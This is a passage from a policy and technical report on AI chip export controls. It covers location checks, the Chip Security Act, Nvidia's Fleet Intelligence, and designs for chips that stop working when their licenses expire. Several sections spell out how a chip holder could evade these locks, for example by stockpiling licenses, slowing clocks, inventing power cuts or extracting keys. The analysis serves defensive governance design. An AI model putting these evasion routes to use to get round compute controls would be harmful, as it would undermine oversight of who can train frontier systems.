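IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but it also wants inspectors, so the two aren't really comparable. In the illustrative fleet, somebody has to visit the sites that hold 110 overdue chips, and visiting a hostile or remote site could easily cost more than the pings.

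CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it finds "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and that it thinks the debate has neglected. It recommends letting each responsible company test the method it prefers before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

### What Nvidia already runs

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. That December, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the company's new location service had no kill switch. Participation was apparently voluntary at first, since Nvidia advertised its fleet-management software as "Opt-In".

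On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for *neoclouds* (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

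The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but a leading developer may train on that many in one place. CNAS estimates that smugglers took about the same number into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million (quoted in AI Frontiers). The new rule covers companies that rent out chips, so it apparently wouldn't cover a shell company that claimed to be buying them for its own use. Nvidia would have to catch that company through its site checks.

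Nvidia also profits from selling more chips, so this arrangement has the conflict of interest that CSET wants a third party to remove.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster cosponsored a House version. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the original bill as requiring security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export, with regular server check-ins as one possibility.

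The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and pings as the options, and the Commerce Department chooses among them. If Commerce required only periodic inspections, chips wouldn't have to send pings, and a holder could go offline without triggering any response.

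The committee also lengthened the deadlines, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains:

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
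| Stronger mechanisms in exported chips | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |

The basic deadline looks achievable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that a government could put in place in about a year. But if the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce could take until December 2030 to require the stronger mechanisms.

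A chip's silence matters under the committee's text because companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This is the deadline from the illustrative fleet, but the text doesn't set its length. The text also permits Commerce to keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip, but doesn't require it. Rehman wants the register made compulsory and the inspections random, since a holder who knows the date can hide problems first.

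Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered the July 2026 move to add three export-control measures to that bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. A December 8 draft of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) still had no bill number, and the chip Act was not law at that point.

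### Can it be done, and should it be?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's own representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America, which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the account.

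The strongest version of the industry's claim is hard to sustain now that Nvidia is prepared to require location checks from some customers through Fleet Intelligence. It is fairer to call the checks untested, because a tool that works for cooperative cloud companies may not work against a holder who is trying to defeat it. CSET's recommendation of a trial period suggests that it also sees a need for testing.

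Nvidia argues that hackers could exploit backdoors and kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. This is a reasonable objection to a remote off-switch but a much weaker one to a location check, because signing a random number doesn't give the party running the check any control over the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a timing check would reveal neither the chip's exact position nor anything about the customer's work.

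The surveillance objection is harder to dismiss. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But under CSET's more robust design, one body, possibly the government, would hold the records, and the committee's text makes an unexplained failure reportable as well. Supporters will probably have to accept either some centralization of the data or somewhat weaker enforcement.

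Some critics also fear that controls will push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. AI Frontiers gives the opposite argument, that a government might allow sales to countries it would otherwise refuse if it could check where the chips are. A buyer in such a country may well prefer a monitored chip to none.

CSIS asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions at all. Location checks fairly clearly can't, because people have to carry out every step after a missed ping. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. If the bureau can't send anyone to the sites whose chips are overdue, a smuggler risks little by unplugging them.

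## How an expiring license turns a chip off

A chip with an expiring license shuts itself off when its permission runs out, even if nobody knows where it is. A remote off-switch works only if the chip receives a signed "off" message from the government, which may not know where to send it. A smuggler can also unplug the network cable, and a metal-lined room would block the signal to a built-in radio. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie argues that chips in unknown, shielded places therefore need a *deadman's switch*, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

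A licensed chip keeps running only if its holder obtains a message that only the issuer can sign. Blocking messages, which would defeat a remote off-switch, therefore doesn't keep the chip running.

This default also stops honest holders' chips, for example when a storm cuts a hospital's data center off from the issuer for long enough that its licenses expire. Petrie suggests making each license last for days to give the holder time to restore the connection or find another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

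### Renewing without a network

A license is a small file, and the chip checks it the same way however it arrives. The owner can copy it from an email or carry it into the building on a drive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes delivering licenses this way to *air-gapped* chips, which have no connection to outside networks. Al Ramiah and colleagues also allow for manual renewal. A company that keeps its chips offline to protect its models can therefore run them for years, as long as the issuer keeps approving renewals.

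Once the issuer learns that smuggled chips are missing, it stops signing new licenses for them. The chips then stop working when their current licenses expire, whether or not they are online.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes periodic license renewal in response to the objection that hardware governance can't cover chips without live attestation. Renewal would be combined with attestation when a connection is available and inspections where necessary.

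### Petrie's firmware design

In 2024 Petrie designed the simplest version that existing chips might be able to run. Each license contains one chip's ID, a license number, the issuer's signature and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

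The chip goes through these steps:

1. It starts up with secure boot.
2. It looks in its storage for a license that passes four checks.
3. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for one and does no computing.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number as used.
5. It adds the license's cycles to its allowance and starts work.
6. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 2.

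Each of the four checks blocks a different trick.

| The chip checks that | Otherwise a holder could |
|---|---|
| The chip ID is its own | Run thousands of chips on one license |
| The license number is higher than any it has used | Use the same license again |
| The allowance is reasonable, for example not negative | Upset the count with a malformed number |
| The signature matches the issuer's public key | Write their own licenses |

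The issuer's public key is part of the firmware. A holder who swapped in another key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature, and the chip wouldn't start.

The chip must record the license in step 4 before it adds the cycles in step 5. Otherwise, a holder could use some of the cycles and cut the power before the chip recorded the license, and the license would still look unused.

The chip can store several licenses so that work continues without a break between them, but this also lets a holder stockpile them. Cutting the power erases the rest of the current license, so a company that restarts a chip two days into a week's license loses the other five days. Petrie accepts this loss because preserving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the holder can't.

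The record of used licenses creates a tighter constraint. If the chip burns a fuse for each license, it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses available for this. To run continuously for five years, the chip then needs licenses that last, on average, at least five years divided by the number of fuses.

| Free fuses | Average license length over five years |
|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
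| 300 | 6 days |

Restarts use up fuses faster, because each one discards a license and the chip has to burn another fuse to open the next. If a government wanted weekly licenses, the chips already on the market might not be able to record enough of them. In that case, the chip could instead request new authorization every time it starts, as Petrie also proposes, but the holder would then have to send a message out and wait for the answer after every restart.

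### What the firmware design needs from the chip

Petrie ranks the hardware features by how much the design depends on them.

| Feature | Why it matters | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Keeps out firmware that lacks the licensing rule | High |
| Storage that the holder can't easily change | Holds the chip's ID and the record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a license at every start |
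| Attestation of firmware version and license use | Shows the issuer that the chip can't return to old firmware and isn't saving up licenses | Medium |
| Several usage meters | Forces an attacker to falsify all of them consistently | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Lets inspectors find physical attacks, or destroys the chip when one begins | Medium |

Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has both of the features ranked high, because rollback protection requires secure storage. The brief doesn't list how much of that storage is free. Foster raises a more basic doubt after reading Nvidia's manuals, which "sort of go both ways" on whether a debug mode can bypass secure boot. If exported chips had such a mode, a holder could use it to load firmware that contains no licensing rule.

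Nvidia could install the firmware on new chips at the factory and raise the rollback counter, but holders would have to update chips already sold. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Those incentives would probably persuade a cloud company, but a smuggler whose chips already run without the update has no reason to install it.

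The design is therefore better suited to chips that haven't shipped yet. CNAS (2024) proposed early firmware licenses, linked to the terms of the export approval, as an extra precaution for already planned exports to places with a high risk of smuggling.

### Thousands of small locks

The firmware design has a few central points, such as the start-up check, and defeating one of them may unlock the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 hardware design instead spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licenses independently and does a small job the chip needs, such as handling some of the additions or routing data. If even some of the blocks stop, the chip's results will be wrong. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits inside them.

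A security block works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so it does nothing.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce with a *ring oscillator*, a loop of logic gates whose timing is slightly irregular.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the holder sends them to the issuer.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for each nonce.
5. Each block checks its license against the issuer's public key and adds to its allowance.
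6. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops doing its job.

The factory builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody can change it later, by mistake or on purpose. The circuits that carry nonces and licenses around the chip need much less protection, because a block treats everything from outside as untrusted.

The chip doesn't need to burn a fuse to record a used license, because an old license contains an old nonce and the block rejects it. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day, the issuer would sign about 36 trillion licenses in five years. The chance that a new nonce matches one in any of those licenses is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

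This makes power cuts more disruptive for an air-gapped site. After a one-minute outage, every block is back at zero with a new nonce, and any license prepared for the old nonce is useless. Someone has to take the new nonces to the issuer and bring back matching licenses before the chips can work, so an honest operator would presumably want very good backup power. Under the firmware design, the site could have loaded its next license from storage.

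Renewal also sends more data out of the building. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes, which is consistent with a single chip that has several hundred blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and a site with 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes at every renewal. The issuer would have to sign a billion licenses in reply. The data would fit on a memory stick, but the site's security staff couldn't tell by inspecting it whether the random numbers were nonces or an encrypted copy of a secret model. Petrie acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centers may worry about this.

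### Room on the chip

The largest part of a security block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built one with just under 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate that makes about 36,000 transistors. One published random number generator needs only about 70. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000, so the total for 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

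An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up 0.5% of it.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit for each block, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that defenses against electrical attacks take up a lot of space. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip, and 2,000 would use 0.5%.

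Space on the chip is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout without slowing the chip, and a design flaw in the blocks could stop chips that have valid licenses. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where signals have time to spare, and notes that designers already manage similar risks with many other bought-in components.

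### Other kinds of lock

Petrie also sketches blocks that work in different ways, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock the whole chip. One variant replaces the random nonce with a counter made of *antifuses*, tiny links that a high voltage makes permanently conductive. Daily licenses over five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. Another variant replaces public-key signatures, which a future quantum computer might break, with a secret key that the block and the issuer share.

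The simplest variant uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the issuer a copy. Every month the block picks 50 of them at random, and a valid license has to contain those 50 bits. After about 100 licenses, a holder who had kept them all would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next license. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> possibilities would take about a year, and a correct guess would yield only one more license. Unlike the main design, this variant relies on a shared secret that the holder could steal.

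A separate proposal, FlexHEG, would put the lock in a single *guarantee processor*, which would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would handle everything going in or out, including time-limited licenses. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much passing all the chip's data through another processor would slow it.

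### Cycles, operations or days

A license has to measure something, and the choice affects both the hardware and who bears the cost.

| The license counts | The chip needs | What uses up the license |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | A cycle counter that the holder can't reset | Running time |
| Operations | Secure meters on the arithmetic circuits | Work done |
| Calendar time | A clock that keeps time without power or a network | Passing days, even if the chip is off |

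Petrie chose cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and the count roughly tracks how long the chip has been in use. Chips probably also have several clocks that the firmware could compare to detect tampering. But a cycle count doesn't measure how much work the chip did, so a holder with more efficient software gets more training out of the same license.

Counting operations comes closer to what the law regulates. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to give each chip a budget of operations, so that a large training run needs fresh approval. AI chips already have performance counters that can track operations, built for finding faults and tuning speed, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them. A secure counter would have to reset only when permitted, such as at a renewal. It would also need to cover different kinds of arithmetic, since counting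 only floating-point operations would miss matrix calculations done with integers.

A budget for one chip doesn't limit a whole training run either. If each chip may do 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a holder with 10,000 chips can reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and a holder with 100,000 can reach ten times that. To limit the run, the issuer has to know how many chips the holder owns and divide the total number of operations allowed among them.

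Calendar time is the easiest unit to understand, and a dated license expires even if the holder saves it for later. But the chip's clock has to stay accurate for months without outside help. O'Gara and colleagues describe a secure counter that corrects for changes in temperature and pressure, since a holder could try to slow it by altering its surroundings or power supply. A battery inside the chip's enclosure could keep the counter running during shipping and storage. If the battery ran out, the chip would have to treat its license as expired, because otherwise a holder could evade the deadline by removing the battery. An honest company also loses licensed time on days when its chips sit idle.

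Meters also need to keep their count through power cuts. Flash memory wears out if the chip rewrites it too often, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a small capacitor that supplies enough energy for one last save when the power fails. A cheaper option is to count a fixed amount of use at every start. If the saved count could be up to an hour out of date, adding an hour of use each time would ensure that the holder gained nothing by cutting the power.

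Comparing several meters helps only if a mismatch has consequences. Petrie proposes that the chip discard the rest of its current license when the meters disagree. An honest holder with a faulty sensor would then lose at most one license's worth of running time.

### Halting or slowing down

When the allowance reaches zero, Petrie's chips halt, while RAND's drop to 1% of normal performance. The difference is small for a large cluster, because 100,000 chips at 1% do the work of 1,000 at full performance.

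A milder slowdown would leave the holder with much more computing power. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The circuits add a negligible amount of hardware, roughly 10,000 one-bit memory cells or fewer. Even an 80% cut would leave a holder of 100,000 chips with the equivalent of 20,000, which is still a large cluster.

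The effect also varied with the task. Shrinking a shared memory cache slowed a language model badly while it read its prompt but hardly at all while it wrote its answer. Adding delay to the same cache had the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues tested the circuits only on finished models, so they did not measure how much the circuits would slow training. They intend the mechanism mainly for restraining a suspicious AI system without shutting down everything else on the chip, which suits a gradual slowdown. For an expired license, halting the chip or something close to RAND's 1% is more suitable.

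### Foster's six-month license

Foster proposes a simpler arrangement in which each license lasts about six months. Whenever the chip starts, it checks the expiry date against a trusted timer, and it doesn't finish starting if the date has passed. The timer could be online, but Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain a suitable one in their *Trusted Platform Module*, a small security component.

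Ten licenses would cover five years, so even a few dozen free fuses would be enough to record them. Each renewal would also give the government a chance to ask what the holder is doing with the chips. In Foster's example, if Elon Musk decided to stop reporting, the issuer could raise the matter when his licenses came up for renewal.

A chip that checks its license only at start-up can keep running after the license expires, as long as it doesn't restart. Large clusters have frequent faults, so many chips would restart anyway, but a holder facing a refusal would try to keep the rest running. Foster offers the start-up check only as an example. A chip could repeat the check every hour while working, much as Petrie's design keeps comparing its meter with the allowance.

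If the license timer stops when the module loses power, a six-month license lasts for six months of running time rather than six calendar months, and a smuggler can store chips in a warehouse without using up their licenses. Even if the timer works perfectly, a holder who is refused a renewal may have months left on the current license.

Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing improperly licensed ones from starting. The Act as introduced required location checks but left licensing, in Foster's words, "to be studied but not mandated." According to CSIS, that draft also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Any later licensing law would probably need a way for holders to contest a license refusal.

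Foster now plans to try again in 2027 with stricter legislation, according to an MIT Technology Review interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, verified before a chip could connect. A holder could avoid the check by staying offline if the bill requires a license only to join a network, but not if it requires one to compute at all.

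### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts exist, but nobody appears to have assembled them into an expiring license for an AI chip.

| Component | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure boot, rollback protection and a key for each chip | On sale in the H100 |
| Counters for cycles and operations | On sale, but not secure against the user |
| Paid licenses for processor features | Sold commercially by Intel |
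| Hardware gate that accepts only authorized jobs | Research prototype |
| Firmware licensing for AI chips | Published design |
| Thousands of security blocks | Published design |

Intel On Demand is the closest commercial product, but its licenses cover only certain extra functions, so the processor still works without one. Petrie gives another precedent, Nvidia's 2021 restriction on mining cryptocurrency with some gaming cards. Nvidia had to detect mining specifically and slow it down. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler, because the chip can halt all work without identifying it.

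The closest research prototype is *WADJET* (2026), which puts a hardware gate in front of a small accelerator for matrix multiplication. It runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The processor can reach the accelerator's controls only through the gate. To start a job, it has to send the gate a cryptographically sealed command from an outside authority, and each command carries a sequence number.

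*WADJET* demonstrates, on a very small scale, the gating that a security block would need. However, it is designed to authorize individual jobs, not to grant an allowance that runs down. Its gate also relies on a key that the authority supplies, and the prototype is secure only if the program that loads this key can be trusted. A holder with physical control of the machine could attack that program.

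In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a sturdier version would take six, but cautioned that the necessary details about the chips aren't public. Yet in April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ma and colleagues report a similar verdict, but they take it from surveys of the field, so it isn't really independent confirmation.

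The firmware isn't necessarily hard to write, even though no prototype exists. Secure boot prevents anyone but Nvidia from loading new firmware onto an H100, so outside researchers can't test a license check on the chip it is meant for. Nvidia is the company best placed to build the check, but it publicly opposes kill switches. O'Gara and colleagues suggest FPGAs as a starting point for research when chip designers won't cooperate.

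Security blocks would take longer because they have to be part of a new chip. Ansari quotes a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before the chips are widespread enough. If Nvidia began in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035.

New chips could provide most of the world's computing power sooner than that suggests. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months.

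But that share falls mainly because the total grows. A holder with 100,000 unlocked H100s would still have all the ones that hadn't broken down. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects a significant fraction of the world's computing power to remain outside any such scheme during a long transition. An issuer can't switch those chips off by withholding a license, because they have never needed one.

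## Stockpiled licenses and how long a disconnected holder can run

A licensed chip doesn't stop the moment its issuer refuses a renewal. It keeps working until it has used up the permission it already has. Its *offline running time* is how long it can work after the last renewal:

offline running time = allowance left + time on unused licenses the chip will still accept

Suppose a chip has three days left on its current license, and its holder has saved four more one-week licenses. If the chip accepts them all, it can run for 31 days after the issuer stops signing. This assumes that the holder can't remove the lock.

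The issuer decides how much each license grants, so it can easily limit a single license. Stockpiling is harder to control, and the designs differ mainly in whether a chip will still accept a license the holder has saved.

| Design | Longest offline running time |
|---|---|
| Firmware licenses counted in cycles | The current license plus every saved one |
| Firmware that makes a new request at every start | What is left of one license, or until the next restart |
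| Licenses with calendar dates | Until the latest date on any license |
| Security blocks with random nonces | The allowance built up since the power came on |

### Licenses that keep

The licenses in Petrie's firmware design count clock cycles and have no expiry date. The sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz once in use, but an unused one is still valid a year later. The chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than the last one's, but a holder can meet this requirement by using saved licenses in order.

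The issuer can limit stockpiling just by limiting how often it signs licenses. A chip that runs nonstop uses one of these licenses every 6.8 days, so the issuer can refuse to sign them any faster. To save a week's license, the holder then has to leave that chip off for a week. Saving six months of running time would require leaving the chips off for six months, or running them half the time for a year. The holder gets no extra work out of the chips this way, but can do some of the work after the issuer can no longer control them.

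Each license names one chip, so the holder can't pool licenses across chips, and any saved for a chip that later fails are useless. Spare chips are more of a problem, because a spare that receives a license every week while it sits on a shelf will, without any loss to its owner, have a year of running time saved after a year.

Power cuts create another loophole. A chip loses the rest of its current license when the power goes off, so an honest holder will sometimes need a replacement early. A dishonest holder can report power cuts that never happened and save the replacements. One invented power cut a month would give each chip about 80 extra days of running time a year, even if the chip never sat idle. But if the issuer refused all replacements, a hospital that lost power the day after opening a new license would be without its chips for most of a week.

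### Using one license twice

A holder who could reuse a license could run the chip offline indefinitely. The firmware design therefore depends on the chip's record of used licenses. Signing that record would prevent the holder from inventing a false one, but not from restoring an old copy, which also has a genuine signature. Petrie therefore prefers a one-way counter, which the holder can't turn back.

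In the summary by O'Gara and colleagues, the chip rejects any license number *lower* than the last one it used. Taken literally, that rule would let a holder keep reusing the last license. Petrie requires a strictly higher number.

The limited number of fuses for this counter also sets a minimum license length, about 18 days for a chip with 100 free fuses and a five-year life. Restarts raise the minimum. A chip that restarts every 30 days has about 61 stretches between restarts in five years. Two licenses per stretch would take 122 fuses, more than the 100 available, so each license has to cover the full 30 days. A holder who disconnected such a chip just after a renewal could keep running it for a month.

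### Licenses with a date

A holder gains nothing by saving a dated license, because it expires even if unused. A disconnected holder can run only until the latest date on any license it has. That is at most six months away if the issuer signs one six-month license at a time, but up to eighteen if it signs three consecutive licenses in advance to reduce paperwork.

How long a license lasts depends on the chip's clock. A holder who slowed the clock by 10% would make a 180-day license last 200 days, and one who halved its speed would make it last 360.

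Foster mentions an online time source as an alternative to the module's own timer. This would make the lock much stricter for a disconnected holder, because a chip that has to fetch the time whenever it starts would fail at its first offline restart, even with months left on its license. The chip would need to include a nonce in each request, or the holder could replay an old response to give it an outdated time. This option would not work for a company that has good reasons to keep its chips on an isolated network.

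### Licenses for a fresh nonce

A holder can't stockpile licenses if each one must contain a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet. This is true of Petrie's alternative firmware design, in which the chip makes a new request at every start, and of the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

A security block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a smuggler who unplugs chips to ship them from Malaysia to China can't restart them without the issuer's approval.

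After the issuer stops signing, even a holder who never moves the chips would gradually lose them to power failures. If these hit each chip at random, once every 100 days on average, about 74% of the chips would still be running after 30 days and 17% after 180 days. A fleet whose chips each started with 180 days of allowance would do less than half the work it could have done with uninterrupted power.

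This design has a gap while the power stays on, because each valid license adds to a block's allowance and the published rules set no maximum. Petrie doesn't discuss the consequence, but it seems a holder could build up allowance by leaving the chips switched on and idle and submitting new nonces every day. After 90 idle days, they would have 90 days of running time.

Chips in use could also build up a stockpile of unused licensed work. Suppose each daily license covers a day of work at the chip's top speed, but the holder's training run uses only 40% of that. The chip saves the other 60%. After 30 days it has saved 18 days of work at top speed, which would last another 45 days at the holder's usual pace.

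Capping each block's allowance would close the gap. For example, a license could refill the allowance to three days of work at most. The circuit would need only one extra comparison, and the cap wouldn't depend on anything the holder reports. The issuer could instead sign fewer licenses for chips that do less work, but it would then have to find out how much work each chip had done.

Stockpiling is possible again in the variant without a random number generator. Its nonce is the block's ID plus a counter that goes up by one with each license. Anyone can work out next year's nonces today, so a holder could request licenses for all of them. The issuer can refuse to sign too far ahead of the calendar, but it can't tell from a request for today's number whether the block has used the earlier licenses. The counter also needs a high voltage from outside the block to record each use, and the paper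 warns that a holder might be able to disable it.

Stockpiling licenses does less damage if a chip mixes blocks that use random nonces with blocks that can run on saved licenses, because the random-nonce blocks would halt useful work even if the others had a year's worth saved.

### Asking for proof of use

For the firmware design, Petrie would limit stockpiling by making the chip prove that it has used its old licenses before it gets new ones. The issuer would send a nonce, and the chip would sign it together with the number of the last license it opened. If the issuer has sent license 30 and the chip reports that it is on number 29, one license is outstanding. An issuer that never allowed more than one outstanding license would limit offline running time to just under the length of two licenses, or about 13 days at the sample license size.

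The same report would expose invented power cuts. After a real power cut, the chip opens its next license and the counter goes up, so an unchanged counter would show that the cut was invented.

Someone would first have to add this number to the attestation report. Petrie isn't sure that existing reports include even the counter that blocks old firmware, and says only that the manufacturer could "hopefully" add it.

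The remedy also relies on attestation, so it fails if the holder has extracted a chip's attestation key. The holder can then sign a false report that the chip has used license 30 while keeping that license unused on a drive. The issuer responds with a genuine license 31, which adds to the stockpile.

A stolen key is less useful for stockpiling licenses than for defeating a location check, though. A smuggler can fake a location with the key alone, even if extracting it destroyed the GPU. Stockpiled licenses are useful only if the GPU survives, because they work on no other chip. If extraction usually ruins the chip, the holder will usually be left with licenses they can't use.

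This protection disappears if the issuer accepts a report signed by the server's main processor instead of the GPU. A holder who extracted that processor's key, as in the TEE.fail attack, would still have all their GPUs. So the GPU itself has to sign the count of used licenses.

Limiting how often the issuer signs licenses works even against forged reports. If the issuer signs at most one license per chip every 6.8 days, a holder with stolen keys still has to leave a chip idle for a week to save a week of licensed use, apart from any replacement licenses the issuer grants for power cuts. Combining this limit with proof of use seems clearly better than relying on proof of use alone.

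### What 10,000 chips could compute

The danger of a given offline running time depends on how many chips the holder has and how much work they do. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. In training they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

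Both assumptions fit the H100. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, quotes Nvidia's peak figure of 989 trillion operations per second for a common number format. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38–43% utilization on clusters of 8,192 to 16,384 H100s.

| Offline running time | Operations by 10,000 chips | Operations by 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
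| 7 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 18 days | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 180 days | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A holder with newer chips could do more work than the table shows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. The developers sustained only 21% of that, about 470 trillion, which is close to the 400 trillion assumed here. A holder who reached 40% on the same chips would more than double every figure in the table. Training with less precise numbers can also roughly double the H100's speed. Any such speedup lets the holder do more work under a license counted in days or cycles, but not under one counted in operations.

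For comparison, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4 and Meta used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Llama 3.1 405B. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. There are probably larger ones by now. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates about 10<sup>27</sup> for two 2026 models, Mythos and Spud, based on the size of the companies' data centers.

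| Target | Operations | Time for 10,000 chips | Time for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 3 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 61 days | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 110 days | 11 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 years | 145 days |
| Mythos or Spud (2026, informal estimate) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 years | 290 days |

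With a fresh six-month license, a holder of 10,000 chips could do about three times the computation used to train GPT-4, but only an eighth of that used to train Grok 4. A one-week license would limit the same holder to about a ninth of GPT-4's training computation.

By current standards, 10,000 chips is a small fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, ranging from the equivalent of 615,000 H100s for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Someone who seized a licensed site of that size could exceed GPT-4's total training compute in one day and match Grok 4's in three weeks.

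Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a disconnected holder with a fixed number of chips falls further behind the leading developers each year. How much that matters depends on what the holder wants to use the chips for.

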